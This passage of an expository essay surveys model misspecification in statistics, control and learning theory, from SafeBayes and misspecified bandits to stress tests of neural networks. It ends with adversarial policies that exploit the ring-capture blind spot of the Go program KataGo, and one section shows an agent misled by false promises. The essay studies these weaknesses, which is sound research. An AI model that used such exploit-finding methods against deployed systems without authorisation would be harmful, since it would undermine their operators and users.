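The company could set its own limit, for example that the squared errors add up to no more than 10. The true effect would then lie between 3 and 5 kg. If the methods had given 3 kg and 5 kg, the same limit would have allowed anything from 2 to 6 kg. The range gets narrower when the methods disagree more, because the disagreement uses up more of the permitted error. Andrews and colleagues point out this odd behaviour and propose intervals that widen in proportion to the square root of a measure of disagreement called the J-statistic. These intervals require no limit on the size of the errors, but they rely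 on a symmetry assumption. For two equally weighted methods, it means that errors in the same direction are no more likely than errors in opposite directions. A company that knows both methods used the same kind of patient shouldn't accept this assumption.

The J-statistic is useful even to a researcher who doesn't adopt these intervals. Andrews (2025) shows that in large samples it measures the range of estimates a researcher could obtain at a given standard error, and recommends reporting it more widely. A large value means that another reasonable analysis of the same data could have given a quite different answer.

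### Good predictions from wrong hidden variables

Sometimes the quantity of interest isn't in the data. An economist may want to know how much customers value a product but sees only what they buy. Steinhardt argues that in such cases a misspecified model can predict the purchases well and still get the hidden values wrong, so a variable labelled "utility" may not match what the customer wants.

His example is a shop whose customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but whose data leave out the temperature. In an illustration with invented figures, a customer chooses iced tea over hot tea 80% of the time on warm days and 20% of the time on cold days, and warm and cold days are equally common. In a standard choice model, the probability of choosing iced tea is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is how much more the customer values it than hot tea. The true u is about 1.39 on warm days and −1.39 on cold ones.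 Without the temperature, the model estimates u as zero because iced tea accounts for 50% of sales, so the customer seems not to care which tea she gets.

The model's overall sales forecast is exactly right until the shop changes something. Suppose the shop cuts the price of iced tea by enough to raise u by 1. The model predicts that iced tea's share will rise to 73%. It actually rises to 92% on warm days and 40% on cold days, which averages 66%. The share therefore increases by 16 percentage points instead of the predicted 23.

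If the data include something that goes with warm weather, such as whether a customer is wearing sunglasses, the model could also attribute the taste for cold drinks to that. Or its estimates of everyone's tastes may just become more uncertain. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these effects in practice. He says more is at stake in timber auctions, because choosing new auction rules requires knowing what the timber is worth to the bidders. His main concern is AI systems that infer people's values from their behaviour.

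Steinhardt proposes to judge such a model by its predictions across many counterfactual settings, which are situations that could arise but may not be in the data. The shop could check the model's predictions for a heatwave, a price cut, or a day when hot tea is sold out. Any part of a preference that would affect some choice would then show up in some test. He concedes that a hidden variable could pass these tests and still not match reality, and that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes most of the counterfactuals.

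A commenter who works on causal inference doubts that counterfactuals get around misspecification. He sees them as something a researcher may want to estimate, and misspecification as one of the obstacles. Some methods offer limited protection. In a survey with missing answers, for instance, a "doubly robust" estimate combines a model of who responds with a model of what people would answer, and it is correct in large samples if either model is correct. He also warns that a correlation can hold in many settings without being causal, as with the eye colours of siblings. A model could therefore pass many tests and still fail when somebody intervenes. Another commenter blames the problem on data that are plentiful but not varied enough. For the shop, getting more varied data comes close to what Steinhardt proposes, because a week of reduced prices would turn one of the counterfactuals into data.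 Steinhardt's test seems more useful for deciding what to check than for fitting a model.

### When a larger hypothesis class makes things worse

Adding more hypotheses and letting the data choose can fix a wrong model if the right hypothesis is among them. One commenter on Steinhardt's essay expects that a capable learner faced with a parabola would try other curves by itself and soon find that a quadratic fits best. But Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show that adding hypotheses can backfire if the truth is still outside the class.

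One experiment tested standard Bayesian linear regression on simulated data. The outcome depended on four predictors, each with a weight of 0.1, plus noise. The learner considered models with up to 50 predictors, or up to 100 in a second version, and assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. This assumption was true in one set of runs. In the other set, each data point had an even chance of being ordinary, with twice the noise variance of the first set, or "easy", with the predictors and the outcome all exactly zero. The easy points lie exactly on the correct line, so they look as if they should help.

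Bayesian regression did very well with the correct noise assumption, and equally well with 50 and 100 predictors. When the assumption was wrong, the posterior favoured models with far too many predictors and was overconfident about its accuracy. Grünwald and van Ommen report in the longer 2014 version that the regression's average squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best line available. It recovered eventually, but much later with 100 predictors than with 50. They suspect it would never recover with infinitely many predictors, though an experiment can't prove this.

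This is surprising because the correct line was in the hypothesis class, had ample prior probability, and had the smallest divergence. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) had proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, but only under certain conditions on the prior and the size of the class. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, such theorems need much stronger conditions than theorems for correct models do.

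A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, and an average of several bell curves need not be a bell curve. At the easy points the candidate lines lie close together, so the average is narrow there, and elsewhere it is wide. The average therefore approximates the uneven noise, which no single hypothesis can do. It gives the outcomes more probability than the best single line does, even though the lines in it are poor and together estimate the outcome badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 observations, the average was so far ahead of the best line that someone who believed the model would have put the chance of such a lead below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A designer who monitored this gap would have had a clear warning that something was wrong.

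Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example to be nasty, and the effect is smaller when the easy points vary slightly. But they also cite a study in which Rianne de Heide found the same problem in real data, including daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

The learner in these experiments did well by one measure, the log-probability it gave to the outcomes. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, show that misspecification generally does little harm by this measure. The smallest regret a learner can guarantee in the worst case, compared with the best hypothesis in its class, is about the same whether the truth lies in the class or in a broader set around it. However, this regret leaves out the error of the best hypothesis, and low regret in log-probability does not imply low squared error. Alice also has very little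 regret by this measure, but she still loses her bets.

### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to make the learner trust each observation less. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. Their version first raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

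With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing. With η = 1/2, two observations count as much as one does in ordinary updating. For a small enough η, the method is equivalent to ordinary updating with a different set of hypotheses that contains the truth, so the usual convergence results apply.

The right learning rate depends on the truth, so the learner has to estimate it. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order with each of several rates. At each step, it calculates how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next observation on average. It picks the rate with the best total score. Because SafeBayes averages the scores of individual hypotheses instead of scoring their averaged prediction, hypercompression can't make a bad posterior look good. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing the rate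 fail because they score the averaged prediction, and they pick values close to 1.

In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. It avoided the standard method's large errors when the model was wrong, and did only slightly worse than that method when the model was right. Several common ways of choosing the number of predictors, including cross-validation, also performed badly on these data.

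A lower learning rate can also correct overconfidence. In the weighing example, η = 1/4 gives the laboratory intervals of the right width. But if the laboratory also has a second scale whose errors are half as large as it assumes, that scale needs η = 4, and no single rate suits both. A low rate also slows learning. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) considers learning rates that shrink as the data grow, and finds that n observations then count as only about nη. At a rate of 1/1000, a million observations count as about a thousand.

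Lowering the learning rate would slow Alice down but wouldn't change her conclusion. With η = 0.4, 500 flips would shift her odds towards 45% by a factor of about 190 instead of nearly 500,000, but she would still end up certain of 45%. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplement that SafeBayes can't handle every problem of misspecification. It helps a learner reach the pseudo-true value, but Alice already reaches that value, and her trouble comes from believing it.

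Massari and Newton solve this by letting her learn from her winnings. Each hypothesis implies a best guess, and their rule multiplies its weight relative to the other's by e whenever that guess would have earned the dollar. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the odds are e⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of the 90% hypothesis, and she guesses heads. This works because the rule includes the payoffs of the game she is playing. In a different game, the same belief could lose her money. For example, she would pay 85 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although it is worth only 70 cents.

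## Working out what a wrong assumption does to decisions

Alice's guesses had no effect on the coin, so she saw the same flips whatever she believed. A learner that acts is worse off because its actions affect what it observes. For example, a shop that charges a high price finds out only how many people buy at that price. Some actions also have consequences that nobody can undo.

An algorithm that picks the option with the best predicted outcome also tends to pick options its model overrates. Suppose a route planner knows 1,000 routes between two towns, each of which takes 60 minutes. Its model is right about 999 of them but predicts 20 minutes for the last, because its map shows a bridge that has closed. The average error is only 0.04 minutes, which is excellent for a forecast. But the planner picks the route that looks fastest, so every driver is sent on the one route whose prediction is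 wrong by 40 minutes. An opponent can exploit errors deliberately, as when a spammer tries many wordings and keeps using the ones the filter gets wrong, however rare they are in ordinary mail. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026), misspecification does more harm in decisions because a low average error is often enough for prediction, while a learner looking for the best action needs a low error at every point.

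### Prices that confirm or refute a model

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* examines what happens when a learner's wrong model also determines which data the learner sees. The learner uses Thompson sampling, a common method that draws one model at random according to the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. In one application, a monopolist is unsure how strong demand is and has a mistaken idea of how much a price rise reduces it.

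In the invented figures below, the monopolist considers a high-demand model, which recommends a price of $6, and a low-demand model, which recommends $4.

| Sales lost per $1 rise | Price | Actual sales | High-demand forecast | Low-demand forecast | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 1, really 2 | $6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | $18 |
| Believes 1, really 2 | $4 | 7 | 8 | 4 | $28 |
| Believes 2, really 1 | $6 | 9 | 12 | 4 | $54 |
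| Believes 2, really 1 | $4 | 11 | 16 | 8 | $44 |

A monopolist who underestimates how much price affects sales never settles on one price. Sales at $6 are closer to the low-demand forecast, which is a reason to cut the price to $4, but sales there are closer to the high-demand forecast, which is a reason to raise it again. With these figures, the price is $6 half the time in the long run, and revenue averages $23 instead of $28.

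A monopolist who overestimates the effect has the opposite problem, because each price produces evidence for the model that recommends it. Early luck decides which model the monopolist comes to believe. If it is the low-demand model, the price stays at $4 and the monopolist loses $10 of revenue in every period, because sales of 11 are closer to that model's forecast of 8 than to the other model's forecast of 16. In both cases the total loss grows in proportion to time. If one model forecasts better at both prices, beliefs converge on it, but this only helps if it also recommends the better price.

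### Failure outside the hypothesis class

The monopolist considered just two models. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on learning theory, gives a simple proof that even a learner with low regret across a large class of environments can still do badly outside it.

An agent has two buttons and sees a 0 or a 1 after each press. The good button gives a loss of 0 and the bad one a loss of 1, whatever the agent sees. The hypothesis class contains every environment in which each bit is independent of the earlier ones and its probability depends only on the button just pressed. One policy presses the bad button for as long as the bits so far read 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and presses the good button forever after the first break in the pattern.

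The policy is foolish, but it has very low regret everywhere in the class. While it presses the bad button, each bit is a 1 with some fixed probability p. The probability that 20 bits alternate is therefore p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, when p is 1/2. Whatever p is, the policy presses the bad button fewer than three times on average before the pattern breaks, so its average regret over a million rounds is less than 0.000003 per round.

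In an environment where the bits strictly alternate, the same policy presses the bad button forever and has a regret of 1 per round, the worst possible. The guarantee was true but didn't rule this out. Expected regret weighs each failure by its probability, so failing on a sequence to which every hypothesis assigns almost no probability adds almost nothing to it. The agent could still fail if the alternating environment were slightly noisy. The policy could press the bad button whenever the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal and few neighbouring bits match, which is still very unlikely for independent bits.

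A larger class prevents some of these failures but not all. Suppose it contains every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Two states are enough to produce alternating bits, so a policy with low regret in this class has to handle them. But it can still fail on a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on) and a 0 elsewhere. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. Every environment in the class gives this sequence a vanishingly small probability, although a short program can print it and a real process could easily produce it.

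The designer also can't keep widening the class until it contains the real world. The essay points out that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that includes the agent and is larger than it. If the world contains a second agent that predicts the first and does the opposite of what the first expects, a complete model would lead to a contradiction.

### An agent misled by false messages

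A low-regret policy can still make foolish choices in some situations, so perhaps the designer should require the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the best expected performance under a given prior. The essay shows that this policy avoids the failure just described if every hypothesis makes the bits independent of the agent's actions and at least one gives every finite sequence of bits a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, switching from the bad button to the good one would always improve a policy's expected performance, so the best policy never presses the bad button.

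The protection disappears once the agent considers it possible that its actions matter. In the essay's example, bits spell out a message in Morse code promising a reward if the agent presses the bad button until a certain round. The agent obeys and gets nothing. Another message then admits that the first was a lie and promises that this one is true.

The numbers in this example are invented. Pressing the bad button brings a loss of 1, and each 1 the agent sees adds a loss of 10. Each message takes 100 rounds, about half its bits are 1s, and it promises 100 rounds of 0s to an agent that presses the bad button throughout. Obeying brings a loss of 100, and a kept promise avoids a loss of about 500. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to random bits, 1/4 to the first promise being kept, 1/8 to the first being broken and the second kept, 1/16 to the first two being broken and the third kept,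 and so on.

Random bits would produce a given 100-bit message less than once in 10³⁰ tries, so the first message practically rules out the hypothesis that the bits are random. A broken promise refutes only the hypothesis that this promise would be kept. Half of the remaining probability is then on the next promise being kept, so the agent always expects to save about 250 by spending 100. If every promise is false, it obeys for its whole life. In the essay's version, the agent discounts later rewards and gives up after a fixed fraction of its expected lifespan, which is still a substantial loss.

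No hypothesis in this class involves permanent harm. If the seventh promise is the first one kept, an agent that obeys the first six wastes 600 rounds, which is negligible in a long enough life. The class is learnable, and the Bayes-optimal agent learns it. But the class doesn't include an environment in which every promise is false.

This works only with an unusual prior, one that keeps giving substantial weight to the next promise and almost none to any other explanation of the messages. If the agent had given probability 1/1000 to all the promises being false, it would stop obeying after ten broken ones. The essay's writer also expects a prior that favours simple hypotheses to resist the deception, since "obey and you will be rewarded" is no simpler than "disobey and you will be rewarded".

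Work on pure prediction gives some evidence for this. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by weighting every program that could print it, with more weight on shorter programs. The essay cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that if every even-numbered bit is 1, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts those bits with near certainty, even when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The essay lists the case where the even bits are 1 only most of the time as open, and it doesn't settle whether an agent that also acts would be safe from false promises.

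One could object that all these examples are contrived. The essay acknowledges this concern, asking why any realistic training process would produce a policy that fails on exactly alternating bits. It replies that the goal is a provable guarantee, and one counterexample is enough to show that low regret inside the class doesn't provide it. This is a fair answer to someone who cites a regret bound as proof of safety. It doesn't show much about how often trained systems have such flaws, but their rarity in ordinary use is little comfort when an opponent is looking for them.

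### Traps

In some environments, no learner can guarantee good performance, even if its hypothesis class contains the truth. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, A and B. One leads to heaven, where the loss is 0 in every later round, and the other leads to hell, where the loss is 1 in every later round. The agent can't tell which is which without pressing one, and it can never come back.

Let q be the probability that a policy presses A. If A leads to heaven, the policy's expected regret is 1 − q per round. If B does, it is q. These regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, however long the agent lives. No policy can therefore have low regret in both environments. More data can't help, because the first press permanently determines whether the agent reaches heaven.

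A trap is an action whose bad consequences can never be undone. A prior gives the agent a reason to choose one action over another, but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid a trap. An agent that is 90% sure action A is the right one will take it, with a 10% chance of permanent harm. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of research on the mathematics of intelligent agents, notes that when traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is computationally intractable in general, including when there are only a few deterministic hypotheses.

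Learning theorists therefore usually assume there are no traps. Designers know this is false, since people can die and machines can break beyond repair. The assumption also encourages dangerous behaviour. A standard way to guarantee low regret in a bandit problem is to keep trying every action occasionally, in case it is better than it looks. A learner with a 1% chance of trying a fatal action in each round will almost certainly try it within 500 rounds. To avoid the action without trying it, the learner needs some regularity that links the action to things already known to be harmful.

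Even without traps, learning can be very slow. The same overview describes a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent enters the right password. A wrong guess just sends the agent back to the start, and the rules take only a few lines to write down. Yet if the password is 20 random bits, the agent needs over 500,000 guesses on average.

### A controller with no margin for error

In Doyle's example from control engineering, the model has the right form and only one number in it is slightly wrong. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller steers a system that it can measure only through noise. It estimates the system's state from its measurements and past commands, then chooses a command that balances deviation from the target against effort. If the model is exactly right, no other controller achieves a better balance on average. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978)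 shows that such controllers are not guaranteed to tolerate any error in the model, however small.

His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, y is the measurement, and w and v are random noise. The number m is how strongly the system responds to a command. The designer believes it is 1, but a motor that pushes 5% harder than expected would make it 1.05. Without constant correction, the system moves further and further from its target.

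The controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where a larger q means that deviations matter more. Let σ be the intensity of w, with the intensity of v set to 1. The optimal design then multiplies its estimate of x₁ + x₂ by f = 2 + √(4 + q) to get the size of the command, and corrects its estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the error in its predicted measurement. Doyle shows that the system can be stable only if

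1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

The first condition limits how much stronger than expected the response may be, and the second how much weaker.

| q and σ | Too strong by at most | Too weak by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0096% | 0.96% |

The true margins can be smaller still, because meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee stability. As q and σ grow, both limits shrink towards zero. Even in the most favourable case, with q and σ close to zero, a response 6.25% too strong makes the system unstable.

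If the controller could measure both states exactly, it would need no estimate, and the same system would be stable for every m above 2/f, which is always less than half the expected strength. MIT's course notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* describe a guarantee of this kind for controllers that measure the full state, under mild conditions on the costs. In Doyle's example, the fragility comes from the estimator, which predicts the state from the push the controller commanded instead of the push the motor delivered. High values of f and d amplify the discrepancy.

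Doyle adds that engineers often increased q or σ because they believed this made a design less sensitive to errors, but in his example it makes the design more sensitive. He also says that similar examples exist for systems that are stable when left alone. He advises checking the margins of each design and suggests that adding fictitious noise to the estimator's model could improve them. The effect depends on where that noise enters. In his example w pushes both states at once, but if the estimator assumes very strong noise that enters only where the command does, the design recovers nearly all the tolerance it would have with full measurements. The estimator is then no longer optimal for the original noise. People who design decision rules for untrustworthy models make the same sacrifice deliberately.

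### How much a small error costs

Small errors aren't always so destructive. Suppose a website chooses which headline to show and describes each one by d numerical features. It assumes that a headline's average reward is a linear function of these features, but even the best linear function can be off by up to ε. How close can the website get to the best headline's average reward?

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that, by testing a small, well-chosen set of headlines, the website can always find one that falls short of the best by at most a small multiple of ε√d, where ε is the model's error and d is the number of features. With 50 features, an error of 0.01 and noiseless rewards, fewer than 300 tests guarantee a headline within about 0.22 of the best, even if there are a million to choose from. That limit is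 22 times the model's error, though the actual loss may be smaller.

Getting much closer can be practically impossible. Suppose one headline in a million pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. With about 11,000 features, the headlines' feature vectors can be almost at right angles to one another. A linear function can then give any one headline a reward of 1 and all the others rewards within 0.1 of zero. The true rewards are therefore within 0.1 of linear whichever headline pays, and a test that pays nothing rules out only the headline tested. The website needs about 500,000 tests on average to find the one that pays. If it only had to predict rewards, it could answer zero every time and be right about 999,999 headlines in a million. For prediction with randomly sampled data, Lattimore and colleagues note that the average squared error is roughly d/n + ε² after n examples, so the number of features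 does not multiply the model's error.

For a website that earns rewards while it learns, they prove that the regret over n rounds with k headlines is at most a constant times

√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n.

If both terms are divided by n, the first shrinks with experience but the second does not. When a website quadruples its number of features, the multiplier on its error ε roughly doubles, so the guarantee gets worse unless the new features cut ε by more than half. Maran and Szepesvári point out that a more complex model can therefore perform worse even with unlimited data, so the problem is not ordinary overfitting.

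Whether the error matters also depends on how close the alternatives are. If the best headline has an average reward of 0.8, the next best has 0.6, and every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the website still picks the right one. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) reviews results of this kind, in which regret per round goes to zero despite a wrong model because the error is small compared with the gaps between actions. But *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds that this can fail once the error exceeds roughly the gap divided by √d, where d is the number of features. On some problems, any learner with a good long-run guarantee then has an average regret per round of at least the gap until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions.

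In some settings the error is not amplified. Maran and Szepesvári study smoother models, called kernel models, for which earlier bounds also multiplied the error by a factor that grew with the model's complexity. Their algorithm divides the set of actions into regions and fits each one separately, so that an error in one region doesn't distort the estimates elsewhere. Under certain conditions on the kernel, the regret that the error adds per round is then proportional to ε, apart from logarithmic factors. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gets an even smaller term, proportional to ε², for learners that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. An error of 0.01 then adds about 0.0001 per round, up to a constant factor. But regret here includes the penalty, and the bandit version of the algorithm needs the size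 of the error as an input in advance.

Long sequences of actions are harder. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) consider tasks of H steps in which a linear model with d features predicts the total future reward of every action to within about √(H/d). With 30 steps and 3,000 features, the error is about 0.1 when the largest total reward is 1. They prove that the number of attempts a learner needs can still grow exponentially with H, even if it knows exactly where each action leads. With two choices at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion paths, and the learner may in effect be searching for the only one that gives a reward.

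Du and colleagues also respond to the objection that such cases are contrived. In their construction, almost any choice of features leads to a hard problem, so they expect similar difficulties in practice. They attribute this to a mismatch between the situations a learner has data on and those a good policy would reach. If the data came from a fixed source, the same assumptions would allow efficient prediction.

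Smaller errors are manageable if the learner has a simulator that it can start from any situation. Lattimore and colleagues prove that a standard method then comes within about ε√d/(1 − γ)² of the best policy, where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one's. With an error of ε = 0.0001 and d = 100 features, this is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99, ignoring constants. The largest possible totals are 10 and 100, so looking ten times as far ahead raises the relative loss from 1% to 10%. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies guarantees that hold even when some situations have large errors, as long as the errors meet a weaker, local condition.

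A designer could also let the learner choose among several model classes. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, shows that the penalty for not knowing the right class grows only logarithmically in ordinary prediction, but polynomially when the learner must choose actions with low regret.

The influence of a wrong prior usually fades as data come in, but many tasks are too short for that. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site with only a few chances to interest a new reader. The paper measures the error in the prior by ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and assumed priors give to any event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the assumed prior earns at most 2H²ε less over H rounds than it would with the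 true prior.

In each round, the wrong prior changes the choice of action with an average probability of at most 2ε. Over H rounds, the chance that it has changed anything is therefore at most 2Hε. A change can reduce the total reward by at most H, so the expected loss is at most 2H²ε. With ε = 0.001, that is at most 0.2 out of 10 over ten rounds, and at most 20 out of 100 over a hundred. By 500 rounds the bound equals the largest possible reward and is no longer informative. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the bound can't be improved in general, apart from a constant factor, though the worst cases involve many more actions than rounds.

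Even a very long task may not correct a wrong prior when the learner's evidence depends on the actions it chooses. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that if the prior gives the best action too low a probability of being best, Thompson sampling may rarely try it. In the worst case, the loss per round never falls to zero.

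## Testing for conditions the algorithm was not built for

The last two sections stated the truth about each coin, shop and website, so anyone could calculate how much harm a wrong assumption did. A designer usually has only a model and some data, and has to look for signs that the data don't fit the model. Tests that need only the model and the data are a sensible place to start.

### Comparing the data with simulations

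In a posterior predictive check, the designer fits the model to the real data, simulates new datasets from it, and compares some feature of them with the same feature of the real data. The method resembles simulating from a prior, except that it is done after fitting. If the real value is far outside the simulated range, the model does not capture that feature well.

A designer fits Laplace's model of a fixed bias to the coin whose runs double in length. After 31 flips, the coin has landed heads 21 times, and the posterior density of the bias p is proportional to p²¹(1 − p)¹⁰. The designer draws a bias from this distribution, simulates 31 flips with it, counts the switches between heads and tails, and repeats this many times. The simulated sequences average about 13 switches, but the real one has 4.

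| Flips | Switches in the data | Average in simulations | Simulations with as few switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 6.0 | 12% |
| 31 | 4 | 12.9 | 1% |
| 63 | 5 | 27.3 | 0.0008% |

After 15 flips the designer has little reason to suspect the fixed-bias model, but after 63 it is hard to defend. The same feature shows that a straight line is the wrong model for the parabola between x = 0 and x = 1, even though the fitted line's average error is small. From left to right, the curve lies above the line, then below it, then above it again, so the errors change sign only twice, however many points there are. If the errors were independent, they would change sign about 50 times over 100 points.

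The result depends on which feature the designer picks. The number of heads would not have revealed the problem, however many flips there were, because fitting the model already matches it to the data. Counting switches can also miss a problem. A coin that repeats two heads and two tails shows 15 switches in 32 flips, and simulations from the fitted model also average 15, so the coin passes. A check on the longest run would catch it, because that run is only two flips. A designer who tries many features may also find one that looks odd by chance, so it is worth repeating the test on fresh data after a surprising result.

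Using such a discrepancy to improve the model is a separate problem. Passing every check also shows only that a model fits the conditions in its data, which for the line means x between 0 and 1.

### Stress tests

Developers of learned models usually test them on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that were set aside during training. A stress test instead uses inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes several kinds. A designer can compare a model's accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types, or test it on data from a new source, such as images from an unfamiliar camera. A designer can also change one detail of an input, such as "a man" to "a woman", and check whether the output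 changes when it shouldn't.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses stress tests to study models with nearly equal held-out scores. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure could return many such models. Which one the procedure returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the model's starting values.

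This can happen even if the hypothesis class contains the truth. In a standard epidemic model, β is the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and only this difference can be estimated from the early data. With invented figures, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. The early curves are identical, but at the peak 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 4.5% in the second. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can tell the two apart. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use such knowledge to constrain their forecasts.

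For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network that differed only in the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a shared starting point. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary photographs and on several stress tests, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

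| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network did much better on every test, but its copies still differed. On the altered photographs, held-out accuracy barely predicted which copies would do well.

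They found similar differences in a language model called BERT. One hundred versions scored how similar pairs of sentences were, and their scores correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then measured whether each version placed a sentence about a doctor, for example, closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across the versions, the correlation between these leanings and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions therefore relied on gender far more than others, even though they matched human ratings about equally well.

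The medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from their training than on the standard test. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions also varied across skin types, but D'Amour and colleagues could clearly distinguish this variation from chance for only one type, and they call that result exploratory.

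The variation between copies helps a designer decide what to do. If every copy fails in the same way, the problem is probably in the data. One skin cancer model, for example, had learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. If some copies pass and others fail, the designer can choose among them, or add a constraint, without necessarily losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. But a designer can only test for conditions that someone has thought of. The researchers tested with an unfamiliar camera because they knew clinics use different cameras.

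### Searching for failures with an opponent

A designer can also train a second program to find conditions in which the first does badly. A well-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). An attacker could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but could otherwise only make legal moves.

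Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A new attacker trained against that version exploited a different weakness. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

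This attacker won every game against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, called visits, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo but does not remove the weakness. When the researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it examine a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

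The attacker is a poor Go player, and a novice on the research team beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 against the strongest program on a public server. The expert also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

An amateur can see the blunder because the rule of capture is the same for every shape. A ring is one group, and it is captured when its last empty neighbouring point is filled. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily explain the defence to beginners, but that KataGo fails to represent ring shapes properly. They suspect this is because KataGo trained only against itself. An opponent with the same weakness seldom exploits it, so self-play did little to correct the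 weakness.

The researchers tested three defences against newly trained attackers. In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, starting in December 2022. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the third, they built a strong Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer.

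| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, end of 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, end of 2023 | Tricks the defender into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
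| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

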